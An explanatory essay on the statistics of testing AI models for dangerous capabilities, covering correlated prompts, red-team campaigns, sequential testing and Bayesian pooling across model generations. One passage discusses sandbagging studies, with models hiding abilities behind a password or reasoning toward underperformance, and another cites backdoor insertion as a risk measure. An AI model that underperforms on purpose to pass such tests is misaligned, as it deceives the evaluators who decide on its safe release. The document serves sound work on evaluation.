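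These results undercut the advice to give up on testing for rare harms, at least for a developer with full access to the model. They help less with a verdict of "absent", because both methods need some failures. Kim and colleagues left out model-problem combinations where errors were too rare to find, and Reichherzer and colleagues can extrapolate only if the amplified model fails at least once. Safety training usually suppresses something the model can already do, so reversing that training should bring the behaviour back. If the model never had the ability, amplification may produce nothing, and the evaluator then has another null result.

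### Prompts that resemble each other

These figures assume independent trials, which real tests rarely have. Evaluators often write many prompts from one template or give a model the same prompt several times, and a model that fails one trial in such a group will tend to fail the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to get the effective sample size. Here m is the number of trials in each group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are (1 means identical).

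Correlation between answers can severely reduce the amount of independent evidence. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. ρ was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers provided as much evidence as about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, had questions in groups of about 45 with ρ at about 0.9, so each group provided little more evidence than one question.

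Repeating the same prompts adds little evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that however often an evaluator repeats a prompt, its effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. At a ρ of 0.258, the limit is just under four independent answers per prompt, so an evaluator who wanted the equivalent of 2,995 independent trials would need at least 773 different prompts.

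If a model fails every trial in a dangerous-capability evaluation, the results don't vary, so they contain no information about ρ. The evaluator has to measure ρ on a model that sometimes succeeds, or assume a cautious value.

Kaur also advises against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials. The better method is a beta-binomial model, which gives each group of prompts its own success rate. Suppose a test has 300 prompts in 30 groups of ten, with ρ at 0.1, and the model's average success rate is 1%. The chance that it fails all 300 is about 12%, compared with 5% if the prompts were independent. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take 43 groups, or 430 prompts.

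### Campaigns and positive controls

Kaur counts a hundred prompts as one trial if a single red-teamer tries them all, adjusting each one in light of the last answer. The prompts all depend on the same person's ideas, so they will tend to fail together if those ideas are wrong. A second trial requires a fresh start with a different tester, or at least a new random seed, and no shared notes. By this count, the expert who spent two days testing Claude Opus 4 against the ASL-4 threshold ran one trial.

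But one good campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against a model with the capability, and q₀ the chance that it reports success against a model without it. A failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). In Kaur's illustration, q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, so each failure divides the odds that the model has the capability by nine. Three failed campaigns meet the regulator's τ of 0.01, which would take 9,204 fixed prompts at a rate of 0.1%.

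A high q₁ helps little if q₀ is also high. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 85%, the evaluator would need twelve failed campaigns. Both could be this high if testers count any alarming text as a success, because they could get such text out of almost any model.

The evaluator can measure q₁ by running campaigns on a positive control, then improve the method before using it on the new model. Suppose testers find the capability in the control only 30% of the time, and never report it where it is absent. They would need thirteen failed campaigns to reach a τ of 0.01. If better tools raised the detection rate to 90%, they would need two.

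The control also needs enough trials. If testers find the capability in nine campaigns out of ten, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is only about 61%, so a cautious evaluator would plan for five failed campaigns. Estimates of q₀ can be equally imprecise. *Phantom Gains* (2026) used eleven repeated evaluations to measure how often a model seems to gain abilities when it hasn't changed. An estimate from only four of those evaluations could have been anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four the researchers picked.

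A successful control doesn't make up for a small test of the new model. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion and audio that used physiological recordings, had positive controls that passed. But a later calculation in the paper showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual, so the null result was uninformative.

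The hardest question is whether the control resembles the model under test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used models that hid their abilities unless the user supplied a password. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the full ability in all of them. The researchers caution that abilities could be harder to elicit from a model that reasons its way to underperforming. If so, an evaluator who measured q₁ on the password-protected models would give too much weight to a failed elicitation on the model under test.

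### Testing for many capabilities at once

Suppose a model has ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at the tolerable rate of 1%, and the evaluator runs 299 separate trials for each. The chance of at least one false clearance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose two standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error by the number of capabilities, so with ten capabilities each test gets 0.5% and needs 528 clean trials. The number of trials per test grows slowly, reaching 757 for a hundred capabilities. The Simes correction is less strict. It ranks the tests from the strongest evidence of absence to the weakest and allows more error further down the ranking. But it can fail if the tests depend on each other in certain ways, and by itself it establishes only that at least one of the ten capabilities is absent, so the other nine could still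 be present.

An evaluator may not need either correction. If the developer can release the model only when all ten verdicts are "absent", a model with even one of the capabilities at the tolerable rate has at most a 5% chance of being released, because it would have to pass the test for that capability. The corrections matter when the evaluator publishes the verdicts separately and someone relies on each, for example to decide which safeguards to switch off.

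### Whether a capability is a rate

The main objection is that a dangerous capability is not obviously a rate. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, specifies no percentage, and Shah and colleagues concede that thresholds can be fairly abstract. A model's success rate depends on who is asking, how they ask and how long they keep trying.

Kaur accepts that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on the elicitation, the scoring, the threat model and the way the evaluator samples. For example, when Nazeri and colleagues repeatedly gave a model the same prompt, they saw no harmful answers with the randomness setting at 0.7 and four with it at 1.0.

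The evaluator has to say what population the trials are a sample of. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Uncertainty is larger for the wider set because the benchmark includes only part of it. But attackers may not ask anything similar. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that real-world tasks don't come from standardised test sets, and that a model may do much better on them. In the extreme case, a model could fail every test prompt and succeed on nearly everything an attacker would try, and no number of failed trials can rule this out if the test prompts and the attackers' prompts barely overlap.

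Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability, without assuming a rate, as a number that sets an upper limit on how badly a model can score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure could be the number of backdoors the model inserts into a company's code in a month. Under this definition, the evaluator mainly has to show that the elicitation was good enough for the limit to hold, and a large sample is no substitute for that.

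The best reply is to define a trial by the threat model. For CB-1, a trial could be one attempt by a person with a basic technical background to complete a necessary step in making the weapon, using the model with stated tools and a stated amount of time. The population is then all attempts of that kind, and the success rate is clearly connected to the risk. Evaluators already think partly in these terms. Balesni and colleagues describe most capability evaluations as turning each task into a probability that the model can solve it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, tells evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they start.

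Defining trials this way also gives a method for choosing the tolerable rate. Suppose a government expects 1,000 attempts at misuse and will accept a 10% chance that any of them succeeds. The tolerable rate is then about 1 in 9,500, and ruling it out at 95% confidence takes about 28,400 trials with no successes. At these levels of risk and confidence, the evaluator needs about 28 times as many trials as there will be attempts, whatever the number of attempts. This is out of reach for tests with human participants, and even an automated test would have to be very cheap. The calculation still shows how much evidence a claim of absence would require, unlike a figure picked for convenience.

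The evaluator has no special authority to decide that a 10% chance is acceptable. Srivastava proposes that the organisation set the rate before testing, based on its tolerance for risk. For a weapons capability, however, the developer has an interest in a lenient rate, and most of the people at risk are outside the company. If there is a regulator, it should therefore set the rate. Otherwise, the developer could publish its rate and reasoning before it runs the test.

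A minimum can also work for a capability that comes in levels. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place models on a scale of danger and give the tests a sensitivity at each point. The chance of missing that a model has passed a threshold is e^(−S), where S is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level. For a 5% chance of a miss, S has to be about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05, which is also why 3 appears in the rule of three. The evaluator then sets a minimum for S instead of for the number of trials. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivities are difficult to estimate. The tests will also nearly always miss a model that is only just past the threshold, because S is then close to zero.

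None of this protects against an attacker with a much better method than the testers had. That requires a margin of safety, which Clymer and colleagues regard as necessary before a capability test can count as conservative. One way to build the margin into the minimum is to require that the model fail every trial on tasks clearly easier than the harmful one. If a model fails 299 independent attempts at an early, relatively simple stage of an attack, an outsider's better prompt would have to improve its performance a great deal before it could carry out the whole attack. But capable models increasingly pass the easy tasks, which leaves the evaluator with the same ambiguity that Anthropic described in biology.

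## The case for testing until the evidence is sufficient

An evaluator who fixes the number of trials in advance has to guess how clear the results will be. If the plan calls for 299 trials and the model breaks into the test server on its first three attempts, running the other 296 adds little. If the results are borderline after all 299, the plan doesn't allow any more. In a sequential test, the evaluator decides after every trial whether to declare the capability present, declare it absent, or run another trial.

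### Wartime origins

Factory inspectors had a limited version of this by 1929. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sequential Analysis*, Dodge and Romig designed schemes in which inspectors drew a second sample from a batch only if the first was inconclusive. Abraham Wald developed the general theory while working with the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. A navy captain had complained to the group's director, W. Allen Wallis, that ordnance tests ran for thousands of rounds when an experienced officer could often see the answer after a few hundred. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman couldn't solve the problem, so they took it to Wald.

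*Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide. The investigator chooses how much risk to accept of each of the two possible wrong decisions. Wald shares Neyman's attitude to testing, but his sample size depends on the data.

### The sequential probability ratio test

In Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), the evaluator chooses two success rates, such as p₀ = 1% for "absent" and p₁ = 5% for "present". The rate for "absent" might be above zero because graders sometimes record a success by mistake. The evaluator then keeps a running total, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the results so far are at 5% than at 1%.

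- A success adds ln(p₁/p₀) = ln 5 = 1.609.
- A failure adds ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] = ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.041.

Let α be the tolerated chance of a false alarm and β the tolerated chance of a false clearance. As *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) sets out, the evaluator stops when the total crosses one of two boundaries:

- ln[(1 − β)/α] or above: declare the capability present.
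- ln[β/(1 − α)] or below: declare it absent.

With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are ln 19 and −ln 19, or ±2.944. A model that fails every trial reaches the lower boundary after 72 trials. If a regulator tolerated only a 1% chance of false clearance and kept the false-alarm rate at 5%, the same model would need 111 trials.

One success offsets 39 failures in the total. If the model succeeds on the first trial and never again, the evaluator can't declare the capability absent until trial 112. Two successes in the first eight trials are enough to declare it present.

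| Successes so far | Declare present if the latest success came by trial | Declare absent on reaching trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 |
| 1 | – | 112 |
| 2 | 8 | 152 |
| 3 | 48 | 192 |
| 4 | 88 | 232 |

The boundary formulas are approximate because the total can jump past a boundary. In this example, the real chance of false clearance is almost exactly 5%, but the chance of a false alarm is only about 3%, because a single success often takes the total well past the upper boundary.

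### How many trials it saves

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that the SPRT needs no more trials on average than any other test with error rates as low. *ConSol* (2025), which uses the SPRT to decide when a language model has produced enough answers to a question, states that this result requires the trials to be independent and identically distributed and the true rate to be one of the two the evaluator named.

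A test of fixed length that keeps both errors at 5% needs 181 trials in this example, with "absent" declared after four successes or fewer. The SPRT compares as follows:

| True success rate | Average number of trials | Chance of declaring "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72 | 100% |
| 1% | about 113 | 97% |
| 2.5% | about 160 | 54% |
| 4% | about 110 | 13% |
| 5% | about 79 | 5% |

At a true rate of 1%, the saving is about 38%. In a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive a procedure based on the SPRT and report a similar saving, up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

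The saving depends on which test the evaluator would otherwise have used. An evaluator worried only about false clearance could set a minimum of 59 clean trials, rather than 72, and still rule out a rate of 5%. But that test can't clear a model that succeeds even once, and a model with a true rate of 1% has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 trials. With the extra 13 trials, the evaluator can continue testing after a success.

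### Why repeated looks break ordinary confidence levels

An ordinary 95% upper confidence bound has its stated coverage only when it is computed once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. An evaluator therefore can't get the same flexibility by computing the bound after every trial and stopping as soon as it falls below 5%.

Suppose the true rate is exactly 5%. The bound first falls below 5% after 59 trials with no successes, 93 with one, 124 with two, 153 with three and 181 with four. The chance of a false clearance at trial 59 is 4.8%. An evaluator who keeps testing and checking after a success has more chances to clear the model by luck, and by trial 181 the total chance of a false clearance is about 12%. With no limit on trials, it would eventually reach 100%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that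 someone who keeps checking a p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

Wald's boundaries account for checking the results after every trial, but ordinary confidence intervals don't. *CELEUS* (2026), which proposes a method for evaluating language models, finds that existing methods that claim certified results make the mistake of updating an ordinary interval as results arrive and stopping once it is narrow enough. The interval's stated coverage may not hold when it is used this way.

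### Evidence that stays valid whenever testing stops

Anytime-valid methods give guarantees that hold however often the evaluator checks the results and whatever the reason for stopping. Most of them use e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical practice, explains an e-value as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis, because someone playing a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20.

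To show that a capability is absent, the evaluator bets against the hypothesis that the success rate is at least 5%. One possible bet is the inverse of the likelihood ratio from the worked example. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, and each success cuts it to a fifth. After 73 failures in a row, the stake has grown more than twentyfold, so the evaluator can reject the hypothesis, one trial later than under Wald's rule.

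The evaluator could also bet everything on the model never succeeding. Each failure would then multiply the stake by 1/0.95, so the stake would reach 20 after 59 trials, but one success would reduce it to zero. This bet is equivalent to the fixed minimum of 59 clean trials, which therefore needs fewer trials than the SPRT but is less tolerant of successes.

A confidence sequence turns such bets into a range of plausible rates. The evaluator bets against every candidate rate and keeps those it has not yet rejected. With 95% probability, the true rate stays inside the range at every point in the test, so the evaluator can stop whenever the range is narrow enough.

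Several groups applied these methods to AI systems in 2026. *CELEUS* reached its target precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated samples than the methods it was compared with. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used predictions from earlier models' records to choose which benchmark questions to ask next, but found that choosing at random sometimes worked better. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, built an anytime-valid test of the reliability of systems made of several AI agents. The test's measured false rejection rate never exceeded 4.71%, and with the best choice of bet the test became identical to the SPRT.

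*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. It stops testing once a Bayesian credible interval for the model's performance (97% by default) is narrower than a width the user chooses, or once more data barely narrows it. In nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, and with the width set at five percentage points, the tool would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

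This is impressive for measuring performance, but it doesn't settle a verdict. At that setting, optstop can stop with an interval from 3% to 7%, when the rate could still be above or below 5%. The interval also narrows quickly for a model that has never succeeded, before a rare success has had much chance to appear. Pilditch therefore requires an interval five times narrower when estimated performance falls below 1%. The weakest model scored about 5%, so none of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, and Pilditch validated the safeguard separately.

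There is also some disagreement about whether Bayesian methods need protection from repeated looks at the data. Pilditch relies on the principle that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping doesn't matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that Bayes factors, the Bayesian version of likelihood ratios, have the immunity usually claimed for them only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses. These claims are probably compatible. An evaluator who believes the prior can update on the data regardless of when testing stopped, but a regulator who wants at most a 5% chance of false clearance at every unacceptable rate needs a further guarantee. The regulator would also want to know how often Bayesian intervals contain the true value before treating their nominal level as an error rate. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals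 with a nominal level of 94% did so only about 80% of the time, which Pilditch attributes to small samples.

### True rates between the two hypotheses

A model's true rate will rarely be exactly 1% or 5%. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (2026) proves that an SPRT eventually stops whatever the true rate is, but that its error limits hold only outside the gap between the two named rates. At a true rate of 2.5%, the effects of failures and successes on the total almost exactly cancel, so the total moves at random until it crosses a boundary, and the verdict is little better than chance. At that rate, the test takes about 160 trials on average, and about three runs in ten last longer than the 181 trials of the fixed design.

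This matters less than it may seem if the evaluator has set p₁ to the lowest success rate that would be unacceptable to clear, because clearing a model at 2.5% is then tolerable by definition. But someone may set p₁ higher than that to save money. If a 4% success rate would already be dangerous, the test in the example has a 13% chance of clearing a model with that rate. Lowering p₁ to 2% would solve that problem but require 291 clean trials instead of 72.

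### Trials that fail together

Similar prompts weaken a sequential test just as they weaken a fixed one. Suppose 72 prompts come from six templates, twelve from each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. A model with an average success rate of 5% then has about a 9% chance of failing all 72, compared with 2.5% if the prompts were independent. Pilditch recommends running test items in random order, which prevents an early stop based on one or two templates but doesn't add any templates.

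Repeated runs on one task can be even more alike. Bhardwaj and colleagues had two copies of one model work in turn on each of thousands of tasks. When either copy failed, both failed 90% of the time.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' anytime-valid certificate doesn't require independent trials, but it tests a hypothesis about the chance of success on each trial given all earlier results. In the worked example, the evaluator would reject the claim that this chance is at least 5% after every possible run of results, which is a stronger claim than an average of 5%. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 95% chance that a hidden flaw in the test software makes every trial fail, and that without the flaw every trial succeeds. The average success rate is 5%, yet the evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing 72 failures in a row. After the first failure, the chance of a later success is zero, so the evaluator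 can correctly use the e-value to reject a steady 5% but learns nothing from it about the flaw.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* how much such assumptions can matter for tasks with several stages. They reanalyse a published test in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten attempts at each of four stages, starting every attempt from a prepared position. If a failure sends a model back to the beginning, one model's 40 failures support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 185 attempts. If the model keeps the stages it has already passed, the same failures support that claim for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that success is no more likely in use than from the prepared positions, which the test does not check. An evaluator can use sequential testing to determine when there is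 enough evidence for a claim about single trials, but needs a separate argument to extend that claim to an attacker's whole campaign.

### Changing the elicitation during a test

Red-teamers are supposed to improve their methods as they go, which can make a running total misleading. Suppose the first 50 trials use a prompt with which the model cannot succeed, and the testers then find one that works 5% of the time. The total is already −2.06, so another 22 failures would end the test with a verdict of "absent". The chance of false clearance rises from 5% to about 40%, mostly because the total still includes trials of a prompt that nobody would use any more.

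The simplest remedy is to restart the count whenever the elicitation method changes. The evaluator can report the earlier failed attempts but shouldn't count them towards clearing the model under the new method. This can require much more testing if the testers improve their method every day.

Zhou and colleagues offer a more flexible approach for auditors who choose each test case based on the last result. These auditors look for groups of inputs on which a system performs below a required standard. One of the proposed methods spreads the bet over every point at which the auditor might first have found a weakness, so a long unsuccessful start does less harm. In simulations, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could demonstrate it in 15–25 observations.

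Passing a system is harder. In Zhou and colleagues' setup, the auditor sets a budget of observations for finding a weakness. They prove that a valid procedure with a 5% error rate has at most a 5% chance of passing the system before the budget is spent, even when the system deserves to pass. This is because an auditor who is still learning might find the weakness on the next attempt. For dangerous capabilities, this means that the 40% saving is available with a fixed method of elicitation, but an adaptive red team can stop early only with a verdict of "present".

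A weak auditor can also use its whole budget without finding anything. In the simulations, less capable strategies often passed systems that had a real weakness. Zhou and colleagues call those results mathematically correct, because the systems did pass those audits, but warn that readers may take them as proof of general robustness. In an audit for a dangerous capability, such a pass would be a false clearance, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't prevent it.

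### When access ends after 60 clean trials

Evaluators often have a deadline, so a test may end before it reaches either boundary. This can happen even with a generous schedule, because some tests run much longer than average. About 13% of tests on a model with a true rate of 1% would still be running after 181 trials.

Suppose the evaluator loses access after 60 trials, all failures. The total is −2.47, short of the −2.944 needed for "absent". The results are about 12 times as probable at a success rate of 1% as at 5%, but the plan required them to be 19 times as probable. The evaluator should report that the evidence is insufficient, give the 60 failures and the likelihood ratio, and state that 12 more failures would have led to a verdict of "absent". Zhou and colleagues likewise count an audit as inconclusive if it runs out of observations before crossing either threshold.

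If the evaluator gave whichever verdict the evidence favoured at trial 60, its error rate could exceed the 5% it advertises. It would clear a model with no successes or one, so a model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 19% chance of passing.

A developer could fairly object that 60 clean trials exceed the fixed minimum of 59 and give an ordinary upper bound of 4.9%. The objection would succeed if the evaluator had written before testing that access might end at trial 60 and that a clean record would then count as "absent", since that rule has a false-clearance rate of 4.6%. The objection is weaker if the evaluator adopts the rule after seeing the results, especially if the developer controls when access ends and can watch the results come in. The anytime-valid bound from the bet on a 1% rate is 5.8%, and it holds even if the developer cut the test short because it liked the results.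 An evaluator who expects a deadline should therefore include a rule for a truncated test in the plan, and use an anytime-valid bound if the developer can influence when testing stops.

The shortfall here is small. Evidence from elsewhere that favoured the lower rate by 1.6 to 1 would raise the combined ratio to 19, provided the evaluator could justify counting it.

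## The case for using results from earlier models and related tests

An evaluator has often run the same test on several earlier models, and it seems wasteful to ignore that evidence when analysing a new model's trials. One way to use it is empirical Bayes shrinkage, which moves a noisy estimate towards the average of related cases, by an amount that the evaluator learns from those cases.

### Stein's estimator and the beta-binomial model

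Suppose someone measures k different quantities once each, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The natural estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. In *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961), James and Stein gave a rule that does better whenever there are at least three quantities:

estimate = μ + (1 − (k − 2)/S)(X − μ)

Here X is the measurement, μ is an initial guess, and S is the sum of the squared distances of all k measurements from the guess. Whatever the true values are, this rule has a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements.

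Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explain the rule as a prior learned from the data. If the true values vary around μ with variance τ², the best estimate of each one moves its measurement a fraction 1/(1 + τ²) of the way to μ. τ² is unknown, but the spread of the measurements combines the true variation with the noise, so the fraction can be estimated from the data as (k − 2)/S. If the measurements vary little more than they would from noise alone, the rule moves them most of the way to μ.

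Efron and Morris tried this on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 at-bats in 1970 to predict his batting average for the rest of the season. The rule moved each player's early average about 79% of the way towards the group average. The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the new estimate was closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players.

For tests that end in success or failure, the usual version is the beta-binomial model. A beta distribution, Beta(a, b), describes what the evaluator believes about a success rate, and it works like a record of a successes and b failures. After s successes in n new trials it becomes Beta(a + s, b + n − s), which has a mean of

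(a + s)/(a + b + n)

This is a weighted average of the new rate, s/n, and the prior mean, a/(a + b), with weights n and a + b.

The prior gets more weight when the earlier cases were similar to each other. Carnegie Mellon University's *beta binomial* uses a standard teaching example, in which 70 past experiments on tumours in rats help to interpret a 71st. According to R Documentation's *rats {BayesDA}*, the past experiments imply a prior of about Beta(1.4, 8.6). This prior carries only as much weight as data from about ten rats, because tumour rates varied so much between experiments.

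### Six successes in 40 trials

Suppose thorough tests of four earlier models found success rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4%, from the oldest model to the newest. The mean, m, is about 2%. To match the spread of the four rates, the evaluator sets a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1, where v is their variance. This gives about 101, so Beta(2, 98) is a reasonable prior, equivalent to 100 trials with two successes. (Four models are a thin basis for a prior, and a fully Bayesian analysis would treat a and b as uncertain too.)

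The evaluator now runs 40 trials on a new model, and the capability threshold is a success rate of 5%. If the model succeeds six times, its raw rate is 15%, but the pooled rate is 8/140, or 5.7%. The probability that the true rate exceeds 5% is then 61%. If the model fails all 40 trials, the pooled rate is 2/140, or 1.4%, and the probability that the true rate exceeds 5% is 0.7%.

In both cases, an evaluator who ignored the earlier models would reach a different verdict from one who pooled the results. Six successes in 40 trials would support a verdict of "present" on an ordinary test, because a model with a true rate of 5% would succeed six or more times only 1.4% of the time. Forty trials with no successes would support neither verdict, because ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 such trials. Pooling makes "present" and "absent" about equally likely in the first case and firmly supports "absent"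 in the second.

The "absent" verdict depends little on the new model's own results. Under the prior, the probability of exceeding 5% is only 3.9% before any testing. An evaluator willing to clear any model with a probability below 5% could have cleared this one without running a trial.

### What small tests gain

The best reason to pool anyway is that small tests often give extreme results by luck. A model with a true success rate of 2% has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which would give it a raw rate of 10% or more. With the prior above, one success in ten gives a pooled rate of 2.7%. An evaluator who runs dozens of small tests and reacts to the highest raw rates will spend a lot of effort investigating results caused by chance.

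Efron and Morris show this with infection rates for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic disease, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above what its population's ages would predict, but its sample was so small that the standard error was 30 points. Their method cut the estimated excess to 3.5%. The second city was 21% above its expected rate, with a standard error of about 4 points, and its estimate fell only to 19%. The second city therefore ranked above the first, which seems right, since the first was probably at the top by chance.

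*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute built for applying this to AI tests. It uses hierarchical models, which group attempts by task, tasks by domain and domains by AI model, and let the estimates at each level inform the others. The researchers argue that evaluators will need this because a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run, which may leave fewer than 20 results per evaluation. They also give the example of a threshold at 25% correct. A score of 24.9% is no more reassuring than one of 25.1%, and an evaluator who reports only the score has no principled way to handle either.

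Their demonstrations use public benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging all the answers gives about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance halfway between the two scores. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for agents, AI models usually either passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt. A beta-binomial model that gave each task its own success rate fitted those results much better than a model that didn't.

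*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at ICML in 2026, compares this approach with three others. When the amount of data changed, the approach's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times as stable as those from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. Stability is useful, but an estimate can also be stable because it rests mostly on its prior. NIST likewise found that such models, when well specified, estimate uncertainty more efficiently but require more assumptions, only some of which an evaluator can check.

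Luettgau and colleagues suggest going further, by using each evaluation's results as the prior for the next, or by predicting a model's abilities from those of related models before anyone tests it. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), another proposal for Bayesian evaluation, more cautiously supports reusing prior evidence "when justified". For dangerous capabilities, most of the difficulty is in deciding when reuse is justified.

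Earlier results can also raise concern. Bayes BATS's *Bayes in STEM Fields* describes a small toxicology study that found no significant difference in the rate of a tumour between groups of rats (p = 0.57). Government toxicologists disagreed, because none of the 460 untreated female rats in six earlier studies had developed that tumour. An evaluator could reason in the same way if earlier models had failed at a dangerous task in all 460 trials and a new model succeeded in 2 of 40. The evaluator would be using the earlier models as a comparison group, so a bigger gap between them and the new model would be more alarming. Using them as a prior would average the earlier results with the new ones, which would hide part of that gap.

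### When the new model has jumped ahead

Beta(2, 98) is a sensible prior only if the new model is like a random draw from the same group as the earlier ones. It usually isn't, since developers release new models largely because they are better. In the example, the success rate doubled with each model, and the prior doesn't account for this. Shrinking the estimate toward earlier results therefore does the most harm when a model is far more capable than its predecessors, which is when a safety test matters most.

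Suppose the evaluator declares the capability absent whenever, based on the pooled results, there is less than a 5% chance that the model's true success rate exceeds 5%. With 40 trials, the model passes if it succeeds at most once. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% would pass 40% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% would pass 8% of the time. The rule works well on average for models that resemble their predecessors, since few of those exceed the threshold, but it gives much weaker protection against a model that differs from them.

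James and Stein's theorem doesn't resolve this, because it concerns the total error across all k quantities. Efron and Morris warn that the expected squared error for any one quantity can be up to about k/4 times as large as with the raw measurement. They deliberately included Roberto Clemente, whom they knew to be an exceptional hitter, among their 18 baseball players. Clemente began the season at .400, the rule cut the estimate to .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season. A worse estimate for one player is acceptable if the estimates for the other 17 improve, but an evaluator can't make up for clearing a dangerous model by scoring 17 harmless ones accurately.

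Something similar appears in METR's data on time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. METR normally estimates a separate slope for each model, which describes how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. In a March 2026 note, METR tried one slope for all models and found that it predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than any alternative. The shared slope also cut the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, from about 12 hours to a little over 8. The lower figure may be closer to the truth, since METR suspects that errors in the task lengths inflate the longest horizons. But METR averaged prediction accuracy over all the models, so the result is weak evidence that the shared slope suits the most advanced one.

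Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This rule could mislead an evaluator when a new model has had few trials. Suppose an old model's interval runs from 4% to 6%, and a new model has succeeded once in ten trials. Without a strong prior, the new model's 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 37%, which contains the old one. Under the rule, the models would count as equivalent, although the new model's success rate could be seven times as high. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing in advance the largest difference in success rates that would be harmless, and requiring the whole interval for the difference to be smaller than that.

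### Priors that leave room for a jump

A Bayesian would reply that these are complaints about a bad prior. The evaluator could improve it by following the trend across models. If success rates have doubled with each model, the forecast for the next is 8%, and a prior with the same weight as before is Beta(8, 92). After 40 straight failures it becomes Beta(8, 132), the same distribution that the first prior gave after six successes. The evaluator would need 161 straight failures in total to bring the probability that the success rate exceeds 5% below 5%.

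Another improvement is a prior with heavier tails, which gives more probability to extreme rates. The evaluator could put 90% of the weight on Beta(2, 98) and 10% on the possibility that the model has jumped ahead and could have any success rate at all. The probabilities of exceeding the 5% threshold under each prior are:

| Prior | Before testing | After 0 of 40 | After 6 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
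| Any rate equally likely | 95% | 12% | 99.6% |
| Average of earlier models | 3.9% | 0.7% | 61% |
| Average of earlier models, with a 10% chance of a jump | 13% | 0.7% | 85% |
| Trend continues to 8% | 88% | 61% | 99% |

The heavy-tailed prior responds well to six successes but makes almost no difference after 40 failures. Five trials without a success would be enough to bring its probability below 5%. The prior helps keep evaluators from dismissing observed successes, but it does little to keep them from missing a capable model that fails because of bad luck or weak elicitation.

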